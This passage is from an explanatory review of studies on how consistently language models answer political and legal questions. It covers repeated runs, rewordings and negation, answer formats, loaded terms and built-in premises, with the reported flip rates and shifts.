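The averages hide large differences between tasks. At temperature 1, each model had a flip rate above 20% on eight of the 29 tasks and gave the same verdict in all 50 runs on about eight others. At temperature zero, with ten runs per task, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on seven tasks, and on one of them the runs split evenly.

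Yagubyan attributes the remaining changes to rounding and batching. The experiment cannot confirm this because it shuffled the order of the two answers between runs. A judge that tends to prefer the first answer it reads would change its verdict after a shuffle even if the computation were perfectly repeatable. The temperature-zero figures are therefore better read as an upper limit on the changes the servers caused in this test.

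### Legal questions that divided the judges

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) repeated prompts with exactly the same text. They took 500 US federal appeals cases in which the judges had split over who should win, and used OpenAI's o1 model to summarise the facts and the strongest arguments for each side, with the names changed. They then put each question to three models 20 times at temperature zero. They told the models to think step by step, and then asked in a follow-up question which party should prevail.

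Claude 3.5 named different winners in different runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. These models date from 2024, so the percentages do not describe current ones. The comparison with politics is still useful because, as with contested political questions, trained people who had the same facts disagreed about the answers.

The percentages are contradiction rates over 20 runs and would have been lower with only five. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had disproportionately many questions on which only one or a few runs contradicted the rest.

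Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models, compared with the 11 or 12 expected if instability in one model were unrelated to instability in another. Finely balanced arguments therefore explain part of the pattern, but mostly each model had its own set of unstable questions. A user could not identify a model's unstable questions just by looking for the ones that divide people.

A legal expert then read pairs of answers in which one model had reached opposite conclusions on the same question. The expert found none of the analysis unsound, so a reader who saw only one answer would have no flaw to notice. The answers differed in the weight they gave to competing arguments. One case depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary. Answers that upheld the restriction concluded that it did not, and answers that favored the other party concluded that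 it did. This would be expected if a small difference early in the reasoning led the rest towards one side, but Blair-Stanek and Van Durme did not trace where the paired answers first diverged.

The researchers also tested o1 itself, which writes out long reasoning before it answers and has a temperature fixed at 1. It contradicted itself on 14 of 50 questions (28%, plus or minus 12 percentage points). That is probably lower than GPT-4o's rate, despite o1's higher temperature. Long reasoning may have made the conclusions more consistent, but the sample is small and the two models differ in other ways.

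### Repeated political prompts in current models

The best recent figures for politics come from POLI-SHIFT, in which Macmillan-Scott and colleagues sent every prompt about loaded terms or built-in premises to each model five times. The table shows contradiction rates for six of the ten models.

| Model | Forced choice, loaded terms | Forced choice, premises | Open text, loaded terms | Open text, premises |
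|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Command A | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.3% | 3.5% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Falcon 3 10B | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8.7% | 5.7% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 10.9% | 17.0% | 6.5% | 17.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also had a rate of 0% in forced choice. Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Large had rates between 0% and 7.0%, depending on the format and the type of prompt.

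A rate of 0% is stronger evidence than five runs of one question would be, because each figure covers about 230 prompts. If Claude Haiku 5.5 took the minority side 10% of the time on ten of the prompts in one column, the chance that at least one of those ten would show a contradiction within five runs would be over 99%. The test could still have missed a few prompts with a much rarer minority answer.

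At the other end, Qwen's five runs included answers on both sides of neutral for 17.0% of prompts. The chance that two runs of the same prompt give opposite answers is lower, between 1.7% and 10.2% averaged over these prompts. Five runs make ten pairs, and when the runs include both sides of neutral, between one pair (one answer for, one against, three neutral) and six pairs (three for, two against) have opposite answers. If a popular service behaves in the same way, that is high enough to affect many people, although most pairs of users would not receive opposite answers.

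Most models had a higher contradiction rate in open text than in forced choice. Open text leaves more room for chance variation in the answer, and scoring it adds further variation. Claude Haiku 5.5's scores for a single prompt varied by about 0.1 points on the five-point scale in forced choice and about 0.5 points in open text, but they almost never fell on both sides of neutral. GPT-6 Luna was an exception, contradicting itself more often in forced choice. A model's contradiction rate in one format is therefore a poor guide to its rate in the other.

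Macmillan-Scott and colleagues switched reasoning off for Qwen and for the three closed models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so sampled reasoning can't explain why Qwen contradicted itself more often than the other three. The results don't show how often any of the four would contradict itself with reasoning on, which is how many people use such models.

The study does not identify the cause of the gap. Temperature is one possible cause, because each model ran at its own default setting. If a model favours one side by 9 to 1, five runs will include both sides 41% of the time. At half that temperature, the odds become 81 to 1 and the figure drops to 6%. A difference in default settings could therefore produce a large gap between two models with identical scores.

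Qwen may also have smaller leads on these particular questions, perhaps because of its training. Differences between servers could also contribute. The researchers reached most of the models through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to hosting companies, and requests for an open-weight model such as Qwen may have gone to hosts with different hardware or software. Running every model at the same temperature on known hardware, and reading the token probabilities directly, would help to separate these explanations. Until then, the gap describes the models as they were set up for this study and can't be attributed to better or worse training.

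### Why a total score can stay steady while answers flip

Studies that score a whole questionnaire report small differences between runs. For *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues had 26 models complete the Political Compass test ten times each, with identical prompts and a temperature of 0.7. On the economic scale, which runs from −10 to 10, the median standard deviation of a model's scores (roughly the typical distance between one run and the model's average) was 0.39 points. Four models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, had a standard deviation of zero, and MiniMax-01 had the highest, at 0.89. Differences between models accounted for about 90% of the variance in economic scores and 95.5% in social scores.

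In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the same test four times each at a temperature of 0.5. For the English version, the variances they report correspond to standard deviations between 0.17 and 0.70 points. The average scores of GPT-4o and Mistral Large on the social scale were only 0.064 points apart, so repeating the test could easily reverse their order.

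Scores can vary this little even when many answers change. Consider a simplified questionnaire with 62 statements, each scored as +1 or −1. A model gives the same answer every time to 42 of them, and on the other 20 it takes its usual side in 80% of runs. Two runs will then give opposite answers to an average of about six statements (20 × 0.32). Some of these changes raise the total and others lower it, so they partly cancel out. The total has a standard deviation of about 3.6 on a scale from −62 to 62, or 0.58 on a scale from −10 to 10, which is within the range found in both studies.

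Random changes in individual answers have less effect on the total score, relative to the length of the scale, when a questionnaire is longer. If the changes are independent, the spread of the total grows with the square root of the number of statements, while the length of the scale grows in proportion to that number. With four times as many statements, the spread is half as large relative to the scale.

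The general-knowledge tests by Pinhanez and colleagues show the same thing in real data. At a temperature of 1.0, the assistant-trained Llama 3 8B answered 61.6% of the questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points over ten runs. Its total score barely changed between runs, even though on half of the questions fewer than nine of its ten answers matched.

The high share of variance that Sakhawat and colleagues attribute to differences between models has the same limit. It shows that the models' average positions are far apart compared with the random spread of each total, but their answers to individual statements could still change when the prompt is repeated.

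### When the model itself changes

A company can replace an assistant's model, edit its system prompt or adjust its safeguards without changing the assistant's name. Because such changes can alter the model's behaviour, Levy Yeyati and colleagues recorded the exact version identifier that the service returned with every answer. People who use a chat app would rarely have a reason to check the version.

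In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes by asking 12 models the same questions almost every day from July to November 2024. They wrote 573 questions about the candidates, the issues and the voting process, and combined them with 22 prompt variations, for more than 12,000 queries in total. Campaign events should not have affected the answers to some of these questions, so if those answers changed over time, the likely cause was a change to the model or to the system around it.

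The researchers converted the responses into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and tracked how these changed. They found both gradual drifts and abrupt shifts. Some of the shifts coincided with updates the companies announced, while others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild but persisted across questions. Cen and colleagues could not trace individual shifts to a cause, but they suggest that developers may have adjusted their safeguards in response to events such as debates and scandals.

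An embedding can move because an answer has become longer, more cautious or better informed, so these results do not show how many answers changed sides. All of the models also date from before July 2024. The study does show that the response to a fixed political question can change during a campaign without any announcement, so a test run in September may not describe the assistant that voters use in November.

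Web search adds another source of change. If an assistant looks up current pages before it answers, the same prompt can retrieve different pages a week later, so the model receives different text.

Researchers can distinguish an update from random variation with the same kind of baseline used for two wordings, by comparing the disagreement between dates with the disagreement within each date. Suppose a model supports a proposal in 80% of runs one week and, after an unannounced update, in 30% of runs the next, and opposes it in the rest. Two runs from the first week disagree 32% of the time and two from the second week 42% of the time, but a run from the first week disagrees with one from the second 62% of the time. Two runs drawn from the same fixed probabilities would disagree at most half the time on average, so a rate of 62% would show that the probabilities had changed between the dates.

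## Rewording the question or changing the answer format

People who ask about the same policy seldom use the same words. Some rewordings change the meaning of the question, so a different answer may be reasonable. Others change only the grammar, a synonym or the answer format. Someone with a settled opinion would answer these the same way, or give the opposite answer when the new wording reverses the question.

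### One statement in seven forms

Huang and colleagues rewrote their 239 policy statements in six ways, four of which keep the meaning and two of which reverse it. The table shows each form, using a shortened version of the statement on vaccination certificates. The last column shows how a consistent respondent who rated the original 6 (agree) on the seven-point scale would answer each form.

| Form | Statement | Consistent answer |
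|---|---|---|
| Original | Organisers should be able to request a vaccination certificate. | 6 |
| Passive | A vaccination certificate should be able to be requested by organisers. | 6 |
| It-cleft | It is a vaccination certificate that organisers should be able to request. | 6 |
| Wh-cleft | What organisers should be able to request is a vaccination certificate. | 6 |
| Support verb | Organisers should be able to make a request for a vaccination certificate. | 6 |
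| Negation | Organisers should not be able to request a vaccination certificate. | 2 |
| Opposite | Organisers should be unable to request a vaccination certificate. | 2 |

A cleft sentence splits a simple sentence in two to emphasise one part. The support-verb form replaces a verb with a more general verb and a noun, so "request" becomes "make a request for". The consistent answer to a reversed statement is 8 minus the answer to the original, so 6 becomes 2 and a neutral 4 stays at 4. A model that answers 6 to both the original and the reversed statement has flipped, because it supports the policy in one answer and opposes it in the other.

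The forms don't always mean exactly the same thing. The it-cleft may suggest a contrast with something else organisers could ask for, such as a negative test. Some opposites also leave a middle ground, so a person can coherently reject both "the tax should rise" and "the tax should fall". Huang and colleagues checked the rewrites by hand but acknowledge that small changes in meaning may remain.

### Flip rates in four small models

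The experiment used two versions of Gemma 3, with 4 and 12 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), and two versions of Qwen 3, with 4 and 14 billion. The negated and opposite statements came from an existing data set, and another Qwen model wrote the other four forms. Nearly all the statements had cleft versions, but only 194 had a passive version and 122 a support-verb version, because not every sentence could take every form.

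Huang and colleagues told the model that it was a voter and sampled its 30 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.8. As before, the flip rates cover only pairs in which the model took a clear side on both statements.

| Model | Prompts on which it took a clear side | Flip rate, from the least to the most disruptive rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Nearly all | 3.5% to 27.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Slightly over half | 0% to 19.0% |
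| Qwen 3 4B | 54% to 68% | 0% to 23.0% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40% to 56% | 0% to 14.3% |

The support-verb form caused the fewest flips, and reversed statements caused more flips than statements that kept the original meaning. Typical shifts on the seven-point scale follow the same pattern. In the next table, the sampling column compares single runs of the same prompt, and the other two columns compare the average answer to the original prompt with the average answer to a rewrite.

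| Model | Sampling alone | Same meaning, new grammar | Reversed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.24 to 0.42 | 0.63 to 1.23 | 1.74 to 2.06 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.24 to 0.45 | 0.53 to 0.92 | 1.58 to 1.64 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.58 to 0.89 | 1.17 to 1.20 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.28 to 0.35 | 0.28 to 0.60 | 1.03 to 1.07 |

The figures for statements with reversed meaning only make sense if the researchers reversed the scale before comparing the answers. Otherwise, a correct move from 6 to 2 would count as a shift of four points. If they did reverse the scale, the smaller Gemma model's answer to a reversed statement was typically about two points away from the answer that would match its original position.

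Most grammatical rewrites shifted the average answer by more than a single answer varied by chance. A one-point shift is enough to turn "slightly agree" into neutral, but reaching "slightly disagree" takes two points, so changes in grammar could move many answers and flip far fewer.

### Why negation causes the most flips

This is partly because the rewordings require different responses. To pass on a passive or a cleft, a model only has to repeat its answer. On a negated statement, it has to move its answer to the other side of the scale, so anything that keeps the answer in place causes an error. A model that answered 6 to every statement, for example, would never flip on a passive or a cleft but would flip on every negated statement.

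A model may give the same answer to a statement and its negation because it responds to the topic. The two versions share nearly all their words, and a model that has learned to associate vaccination certificates with approval may approve of both. The model may also have a general tendency to agree with whatever statement the prompt contains. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models do not fully capture the meaning of negations and opposites, but their flip rates alone do not show how much each tendency contributes.

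More complicated grammar made negation still harder. Huang and colleagues also combined rewrites in pairs, for instance by adding "not" to a wh-cleft, as in "What organisers should not be able to request is a vaccination certificate." With this combination, the smaller Qwen model flipped on 48.3% of the clear pairs, close to the rate expected from guessing. The two Gemma models flipped on 35.2% and 33.0%, and the larger Qwen on 28.6%.

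By contrast, when both rewrites kept the meaning, the larger models flipped on at most 3.1% of clear pairs, and the smaller ones on between 6.8% and 16.7%. The larger models therefore handled unusual word order well when it didn't change the meaning, but still made many errors when they had to connect an unusual structure with a "not".

### Steadier, or only closer to neutral?

The larger models flipped less often and moved fewer points on the scale, but their answers also lay closer together. The smaller Gemma model's answers on two different issues typically differed by 2.10 to 2.31 points, and the larger one's by 1.61 to 1.75. A model whose answers stay near the middle of the scale has less room to move, whether or not it interprets the rewording correctly.

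Dividing the wording variance by the variance between issues accounts for this difference. The result is 0 if rewording has no effect, and 1 if rewording a statement produces as much variance as switching to another issue. The table shows this ratio for the variances that Huang and colleagues report.

| Rewrite | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support verb | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
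| Passive | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Wh-cleft | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| It-cleft | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Negation | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Opposite | 1.25 | 1.05 | 0.86 | 1.04 |

The larger model in each family was clearly steadier when statements were put in the passive voice, even after allowing for its narrower range of answers. It was no steadier by this measure when statements were negated, since the ratio of shift to answer range was the same for both Gemma models and higher for the larger Qwen model than for the smaller one. The larger models moved fewer points on negated statements mainly because their answers to all statements were closer to neutral.

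This is compatible with their lower flip rates, which exclude the unclear answers. The comparison uses two pairs of small models, so it can't show how much steadier much larger models would be.

### Where in the model a rewording takes effect

The method that Huang and colleagues used to look inside the models, copying internal values from a run on the original statement into a run on the rewritten one, is known as activation patching. A restoration score measured how much of the difference between the two sets of answer probabilities disappeared after the copying:

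restoration score = 1 − (distance after copying ÷ distance before copying)

If the two distributions were 1.2 points apart before the copying and 0.3 points apart afterwards, the score would be 0.75. A score of 1 means the copying fully restored the original answers, and a negative score means it made the difference larger.

Each layer of these models has two main parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes the information at each position. Copying only one part's output restored much less than copying the whole layer's output, and in the larger models mostly moved the answer towards neutral. A layer's full output also includes the results of earlier layers, so copying it replaces much more of what the model has computed.

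Copying values in the middle-to-late layers worked best both for rewrites that keep the meaning and for those that reverse it. This suggests that different kinds of rewording affect the answer through largely the same pathway. It doesn't show where a model goes wrong with "not", because Huang and colleagues copied values only at the last position of the prompt, where the model has already combined information from the whole statement. Copying there can restore the answer even if the difference arose earlier, at another word.

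For reversed statements, the patching experiments also used only pairs in which the model had correctly changed sides, because the method needs two different answers. The results for negation therefore show how reversing a statement changes the model's answer when the model responds correctly, but they don't explain why it fails to change sides in other cases.

### A comparison with people

The negated and opposite statements come from an earlier study of older models. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) collected the 239 statements from seven European countries and added three paraphrases, a negation and an opposite for each. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For a human comparison, six students answered the original, one paraphrase, the negation and the opposite of 50 of the statements.

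The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement between two sets of answers, corrected for chance. It is 1 if the answers always match and 0 if they match as often as chance would produce. If "agree" and "disagree" are equally common, it is −1 when every answer reverses. A consistent respondent should therefore score close to 1 on paraphrases and close to −1 on negations.

| Respondent | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite |
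|---|---|---|---|
| Six students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |

The largest model was as consistent as the students on paraphrases, but no model came near them on negations. If both answers were equally common, the students' score of −0.69 would mean that they changed sides on about 85% of the negated statements, and Llama 2 70B's −0.36 would mean about 68%. So people also fail to reverse some of their answers, perhaps partly because a statement and its negation are not always exact opposites.

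The students may have had an advantage because they could remember their answers to similar statements, while the model answered each prompt without seeing its earlier answers. There were also only six students. But the gap on negation is wide, and the later results for Gemma and Qwen show that the problem persisted in newer small models.

Ceron and colleagues also paired each statement with six different instructions, for example asking the model for its opinion or asking it to classify the statement. GPT-3.5 took the same side under all six instructions on 82.8% of the statements, Llama 2 70B on 74.8%, and Llama 2 7B on 35.9%.

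Haller, Vamvas and Jäger reported similar instability on the Political Compass statements in 2024. Huang and colleagues write that some paraphrases in that study caused large swings and even reversed a model's decision.

### Paraphrased opinion questions and voting instructions

Newer tests suggest that size alone does not determine how stable a model's answers are when questions are paraphrased. *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) tested five models on 200 opinion questions, each with five paraphrases that people had checked. The models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither", with random sampling switched off. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the most stable answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also highly consistent. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were more sensitive to phrasing.

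Alhetelah and Ahmad attribute the differences more to post-training and the design of reasoning than to model size. Llama 3 70B's ranking near the bottom supports the idea that large models can still be sensitive to wording. But the five models come from different companies and differ in many ways at once, so the comparison can't establish which differences matter.

In the study of parliamentary voting records, only the instruction to vote changed, not the text of the Dutch and Norwegian motions. The variations included extra detail and different labels for the two choices, such as "support" and "oppose" or "favorable" and "detrimental". Small models switched votes more often than larger ones. The two steadiest models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, also put nearly all their probability on one choice for most motions. This is consistent with their steadiness, because a small change in the instruction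 is unlikely to reverse a model's vote when its probabilities start so far from an even split.

GPT-3.5 looked far less steady in a test by Röttger and colleagues, who changed only the question introducing each of the 62 Political Compass propositions, using ten near-identical phrasings. The model agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when the prompt asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when it asked for its "view". Across the ten phrasings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions, compared with 14 for Mistral 7B.

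These results may differ from the parliamentary study's partly because ten phrasings, like extra runs, give a model more chances to contradict itself. The propositions are also broad moral and economic claims, and it may be clearer what a vote for a practical motion means. A model's consistency on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence of its consistency on another.

### Forced choice and free answers

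Changing the answer format can change a model's position even when the proposition stays the same. The Political Compass offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Röttger and colleagues first gave ten models these options without requiring them to choose one. Zephyr, a small open model, and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model gave one only 75.8% of the time.

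The researchers read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95 of them, the model said it could not hold or express an opinion. It argued for both sides in 63 and for one side in 22. Only six were refusals to answer. A questionnaire that requires a choice therefore mostly replaces two-sided answers with one-sided ones.

Röttger and colleagues then tried increasingly forceful instructions to choose an answer, including claims that the user would lose their job if the model didn't. GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time under these instructions, while GPT-4 still gave almost none. The Llama 2 models followed a plain instruction to choose but stopped complying when the prompt included a threat of bad consequences.

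To get open-ended answers, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to give their opinion on each proposition in, for example, a blog post. They used ten versions of the prompt with different settings, but every version required a clear stance, so the models had less freedom than in an ordinary conversation. GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched those of human readers on 99% to 100% of a sample.

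On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed in most of the multiple-choice prompts but disagreed in most of the open-ended ones. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model showed the reverse pattern on any proposition. Random noise should have produced some changes in that direction too, so the results suggest that multiple choice made these models more likely to agree, that open-ended writing made them more likely to disagree, or both. Different versions of the open-ended prompt also produced contradictory answers on 13 propositions for GPT-3.5 and ten for Mistral.

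Both of those models date from 2023, but much newer models also give different results in the two formats. In POLI-SHIFT, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues collected matching forced-choice and open-text answers. For the seven open-weight models, scores in the two formats had a correlation of 0.58, so scores in one format account for only about a third of the variance in the other. The two scores fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6% of matched cases.

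The remaining 29.4% of cases are not all flips, because they can include pairs in which one answer was neutral. Errors in scoring the open text also contribute to this figure. The tasks differ too, since the model rates a statement in the forced-choice version and answers a question in the open one.

Some results suggest that writing out an answer is itself a cause of the difference. *Navigating the digital spectrum* had eight Gemma and Qwen models write a free answer to each Political Compass proposition before choosing the option that matched it. Their compass positions differed systematically from those they received when they chose an option immediately. Only 12 pairs of prompts per model were identical except for the procedure, so the study treats the comparison as a targeted check.

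Which format better shows a model's position depends on the setting. Forced choice is relevant to an automated survey or a program that needs a yes or no. Open text is closer to what people will read when they ask a chatbot for advice on how to vote, including the cases in which the model doesn't take a side.

### Changing only the scale or the type of answer

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) changed much smaller details of the format. They put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at temperature zero. In one comparison, they asked for the number of an option in one version and its full text in the other. In another, they reversed the direction of the scale.

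The researchers judged the size of the effects against the differences between the average answers of people in 15 countries. These differences had a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of one step on the four-point answer scale. Changes in format often moved a model's answers by more than this. Asking for "2" instead of "Rather important" could therefore change which country's population a model appeared to resemble.

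Comparing the effects with differences between countries can make them sound larger than they are. A national average combines many people who disagree, so averages lie much closer together than individual opinions do. An effect larger than the typical difference between countries may still be much smaller than the difference between two people in the same country.

The researchers tested scales with four, five and six points in a different task, where models rated job applicants' cover letters written to reflect different cultural values. The number of points changed the average ratings by 0.031 to 0.088, depending on the cultural value, and the effect was statistically significant for five of the six values. Because this task involved hiring rather than politics, the figures are only evidence that the number of points can matter.

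Removing the neutral option had the clearest effect. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would favour saving lives in one country over another, for every pairing of 11 countries. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" in 100% of comparisons. On a four-point scale without that option, its answers produced a ranking of the countries.

The forced answers still contain some information, since pure guessing would not produce a stable ranking. They may show which way the model leans when it has to choose. But they are a poor guide to what a user would read, because the same model declined to choose whenever the scale allowed it. Likewise, a study of political questions that omits the neutral option can record a model switching sides when it would otherwise have stayed neutral.

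### The tendency to agree, and how to expose it

Some people agree with survey statements regardless of their content. A similar tendency in language models can look like a political opinion. Researchers can detect it by asking a model about both a statement and its reverse.

Suppose that r₁ is a model's average answer to a statement on the seven-point scale and r₂ its average answer to the negation. If the tendency to agree adds the same amount to both answers, then

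lean on the policy = (r₁ − r₂) ÷ 2

tendency to agree = (r₁ + r₂) ÷ 2 − 4

A model that gives 6 to the statement and 5 to its negation leans only 0.5 points in favour of the policy, and its tendency to agree is 1.5 points. Anyone who saw only the first answer would conclude that the model clearly supported the policy.

Researchers cannot tell from a single statement and its negation whether a model is inclined to agree or fails to notice the word "not". Either kind of model could give both versions a high answer, such as 6. A model that ignored "not" would give both versions a low answer, such as 2, if it opposed the policy. A model inclined to agree would give high answers to both versions of most statements, so researchers need many pairs that include policies the model supports and policies it opposes.

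Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, found signs of two problems in general yes-or-no questions. Many models answered "Yes" more often when the question included wording that invites agreement, as "isn't it?" does in English. The models were also particularly unreliable when a word was replaced with its opposite. Takayama and colleagues traced some of these tendencies to the initial training on text, and post-training did not fully remove them.

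POLI-SHIFT indicates how often models agree with both sides of a political debate when answering forced-choice questions. For each combination of topic and country, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared answers to five statements associated with one side and five associated with the other. On average, the seven open-weight models agreed with both sets in 19.9% of these combinations, and the three closed models did so in 8.7%. In most of the others, the models agreed with one set and disagreed with the other.

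These statements were not exact opposites, so a model could agree with both sets without contradicting itself. A person can believe both that immigrants pay more in tax than they receive in benefits and that immigration lowers some workers' wages. The percentages therefore probably overstate how often the models agreed regardless of content.

A tendency to agree can also distort a model's apparent political leaning. Ceron and colleagues simulated a respondent who agreed with every statement from the voting advice websites. This respondent matched left-wing and centrist parties more often than right-wing ones, because right-wing parties tended to disagree with the statements. On the Political Compass, too, a model that always agreed could end up near the edge of the chart, even though its answers did not depend on what the propositions said.

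## Loaded terms, built-in premises and the language of the question

Someone who supports a policy when a sentence is active and opposes it when the same sentence is passive has made a mistake. A changed answer is harder to call a mistake when one question asks about "undocumented migrants" and the other about "illegal immigrants". Both terms may refer to the same people, but one describes them as lacking papers and the other as breaking the law. A model that answers the two questions differently may be inconsistent, or it may be responding to the assumptions built into each question.

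### When two wordings ask the same thing

A political question usually contains a proposal and some assumptions, for example about the facts or who is to blame. Two wordings are equivalent only if both the proposal and the assumptions match.

| Change | Proposal | Assumptions | What a person with a settled opinion would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| New grammar or neutral synonym | Same | Same | Give the same answer |
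| Loaded term | Same | Different | Usually take the same side, perhaps less firmly |
| Opposing premise | Often different | Different | Possibly answer differently |
| Translation | Same, if the translation is accurate | Same, if the words have similar associations | Give the same answer |

One practical check for loaded terms is whether a "yes" to either wording would lead to the same action. In the POLI-SHIFT pair on Ukraine, the UK would send the same weapons to the same army whether the prompt says "the Ukrainian government" or "the Kiev regime", so a user deciding whether to support the aid could expect the model to take the same side. But the first prompt also calls the invasion "unprovoked", which is a reason for sending aid that the second prompt doesn't contain. A model might reasonably express weaker support without it. Switching sides is harder to defend, because the model's training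 data includes a great deal about the war and the model doesn't depend on the prompt for facts.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues changed their description of the experiment for this reason. In their registered plan, they assumed they could swap the terms without changing the meaning. In the paper, they claim only to test how models respond to politically loaded wording when the policy stays the same.

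The direction of the changes can show whether they are arbitrary. If they are, answers should move towards the side that uses a term about as often as away from it, and the moves should cancel out on average. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues therefore subtract the average stance under the opposing side's wording from the average stance under the supporting side's wording. The result is close to zero if the changes are arbitrary and positive if answers follow the wording, a pattern they call ideological mimicry. People on each side of a debate tend to use that side's vocabulary, so mimicry, unlike arbitrary change, would tend to give them answers closer to their own views.

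### Loaded terms

Averaged over the two answer formats, loaded terms caused flips in 16.9% of matched pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. The rates were 24.0% and 7.3% in forced choice, and 9.8% and 1.2% in open text.

The closed models differed widely from one another, which their average does not show. GPT-6 Luna flipped on 20.9% of the forced-choice pairs, close to the open-weight average, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each flipped on at most 0.9%. Whether a company publishes its model's weights is therefore a poor guide to how the model responds to loaded terms.

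The next table gives the average shift towards the side that uses the term, in points on the five-point scale. For comparison, it gives the average range of answers when the researchers sent the same forced-choice prompt five times.

| Model | Shift, forced choice | Range over five identical runs, forced choice | Shift, open text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.55 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.28 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
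| Llama 4 Scout | 1.27 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Command A | 1.19 | under 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Mistral Large | 1.01 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.01 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.51 | 1.71 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

All 20 shifts are positive and remain statistically significant after the researchers allow for similarities between questions on the same topic. Random sampling can't explain them. Command A gave almost exactly the same answer each time to the same prompt, yet its answers moved by more than a point when the terms changed. Qwen's answers varied most between identical runs, but its shift was the smallest among the open-weight models. In a test that only repeats prompts, Command A would appear to be one of the steadiest models, despite its strong response to vocabulary.

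The shift, averaged over all models and both formats, was largest for questions about Gaza (1.10 points) and gun control (1.01), followed by Ukraine (0.86). It was smallest for immigration (0.28), Indigenous rights (0.41) and Brexit (0.54). The low figure for immigration is surprising, since its vocabulary is a standard example of loaded language. Developers may have trained their models to handle these terms, but the study does not test this.

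The ranking of topics could also change with a different set of terms. A language model suggested the pairs of terms, and the researchers reviewed them but did not measure how strongly each term signals a side. The result for gun control rests on only five pairs, all about the United States. The country made little difference. On the six topics that the study covers in all three countries, the average forced-choice shift was between 0.91 and 0.97 points in each country.

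People's survey answers also depend on how the question describes an issue. POLI-SHIFT did not test its pairs on people, so it can't show whether loaded terms affect models more than they affect people.

### Built-in premises

A premise is a claim that a question presents as true or asks the model to accept. One forced-choice statement in POLI-SHIFT is that immigrants to the United States contribute more in taxes than they receive in public benefits, and another is that immigration depresses wages and takes American workers' jobs. In open text, the same claims become the questions "How do immigrants contribute more in taxes...?" and "How does immigration depress wages...?"

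These premises changed answers by an average of 1.14 points across all models and formats, compared with 0.74 for loaded terms. Most of the difference comes from open-text answers.

| Average shift in points | Forced choice | Open text |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded terms, open-weight models | 1.10 | 0.66 |
| Loaded terms, closed models | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Premises, open-weight models | 0.76 | 1.68 |
| Premises, closed models | 0.66 | 1.22 |

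The form of the open-text questions probably explains much of this. A question that begins "How does immigration depress wages" assumes the effect and asks for an explanation. A helpful answer describes the mechanism, and the 50-word limit leaves little room to dispute the premise. A judge will then often score the answer as opposed to immigration. In forced choice, "disagree" is a listed answer, so the model can reject the claim as easily as accept it.

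Qwen and GPT-6 Luna had larger premise effects in forced choice. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues caution that the two formats set different tasks, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of format.

Agreeing with a premise is also different from changing a policy position. Someone who believes both claims about immigration could write both open-text answers without changing their mind about how many visas the government should issue.

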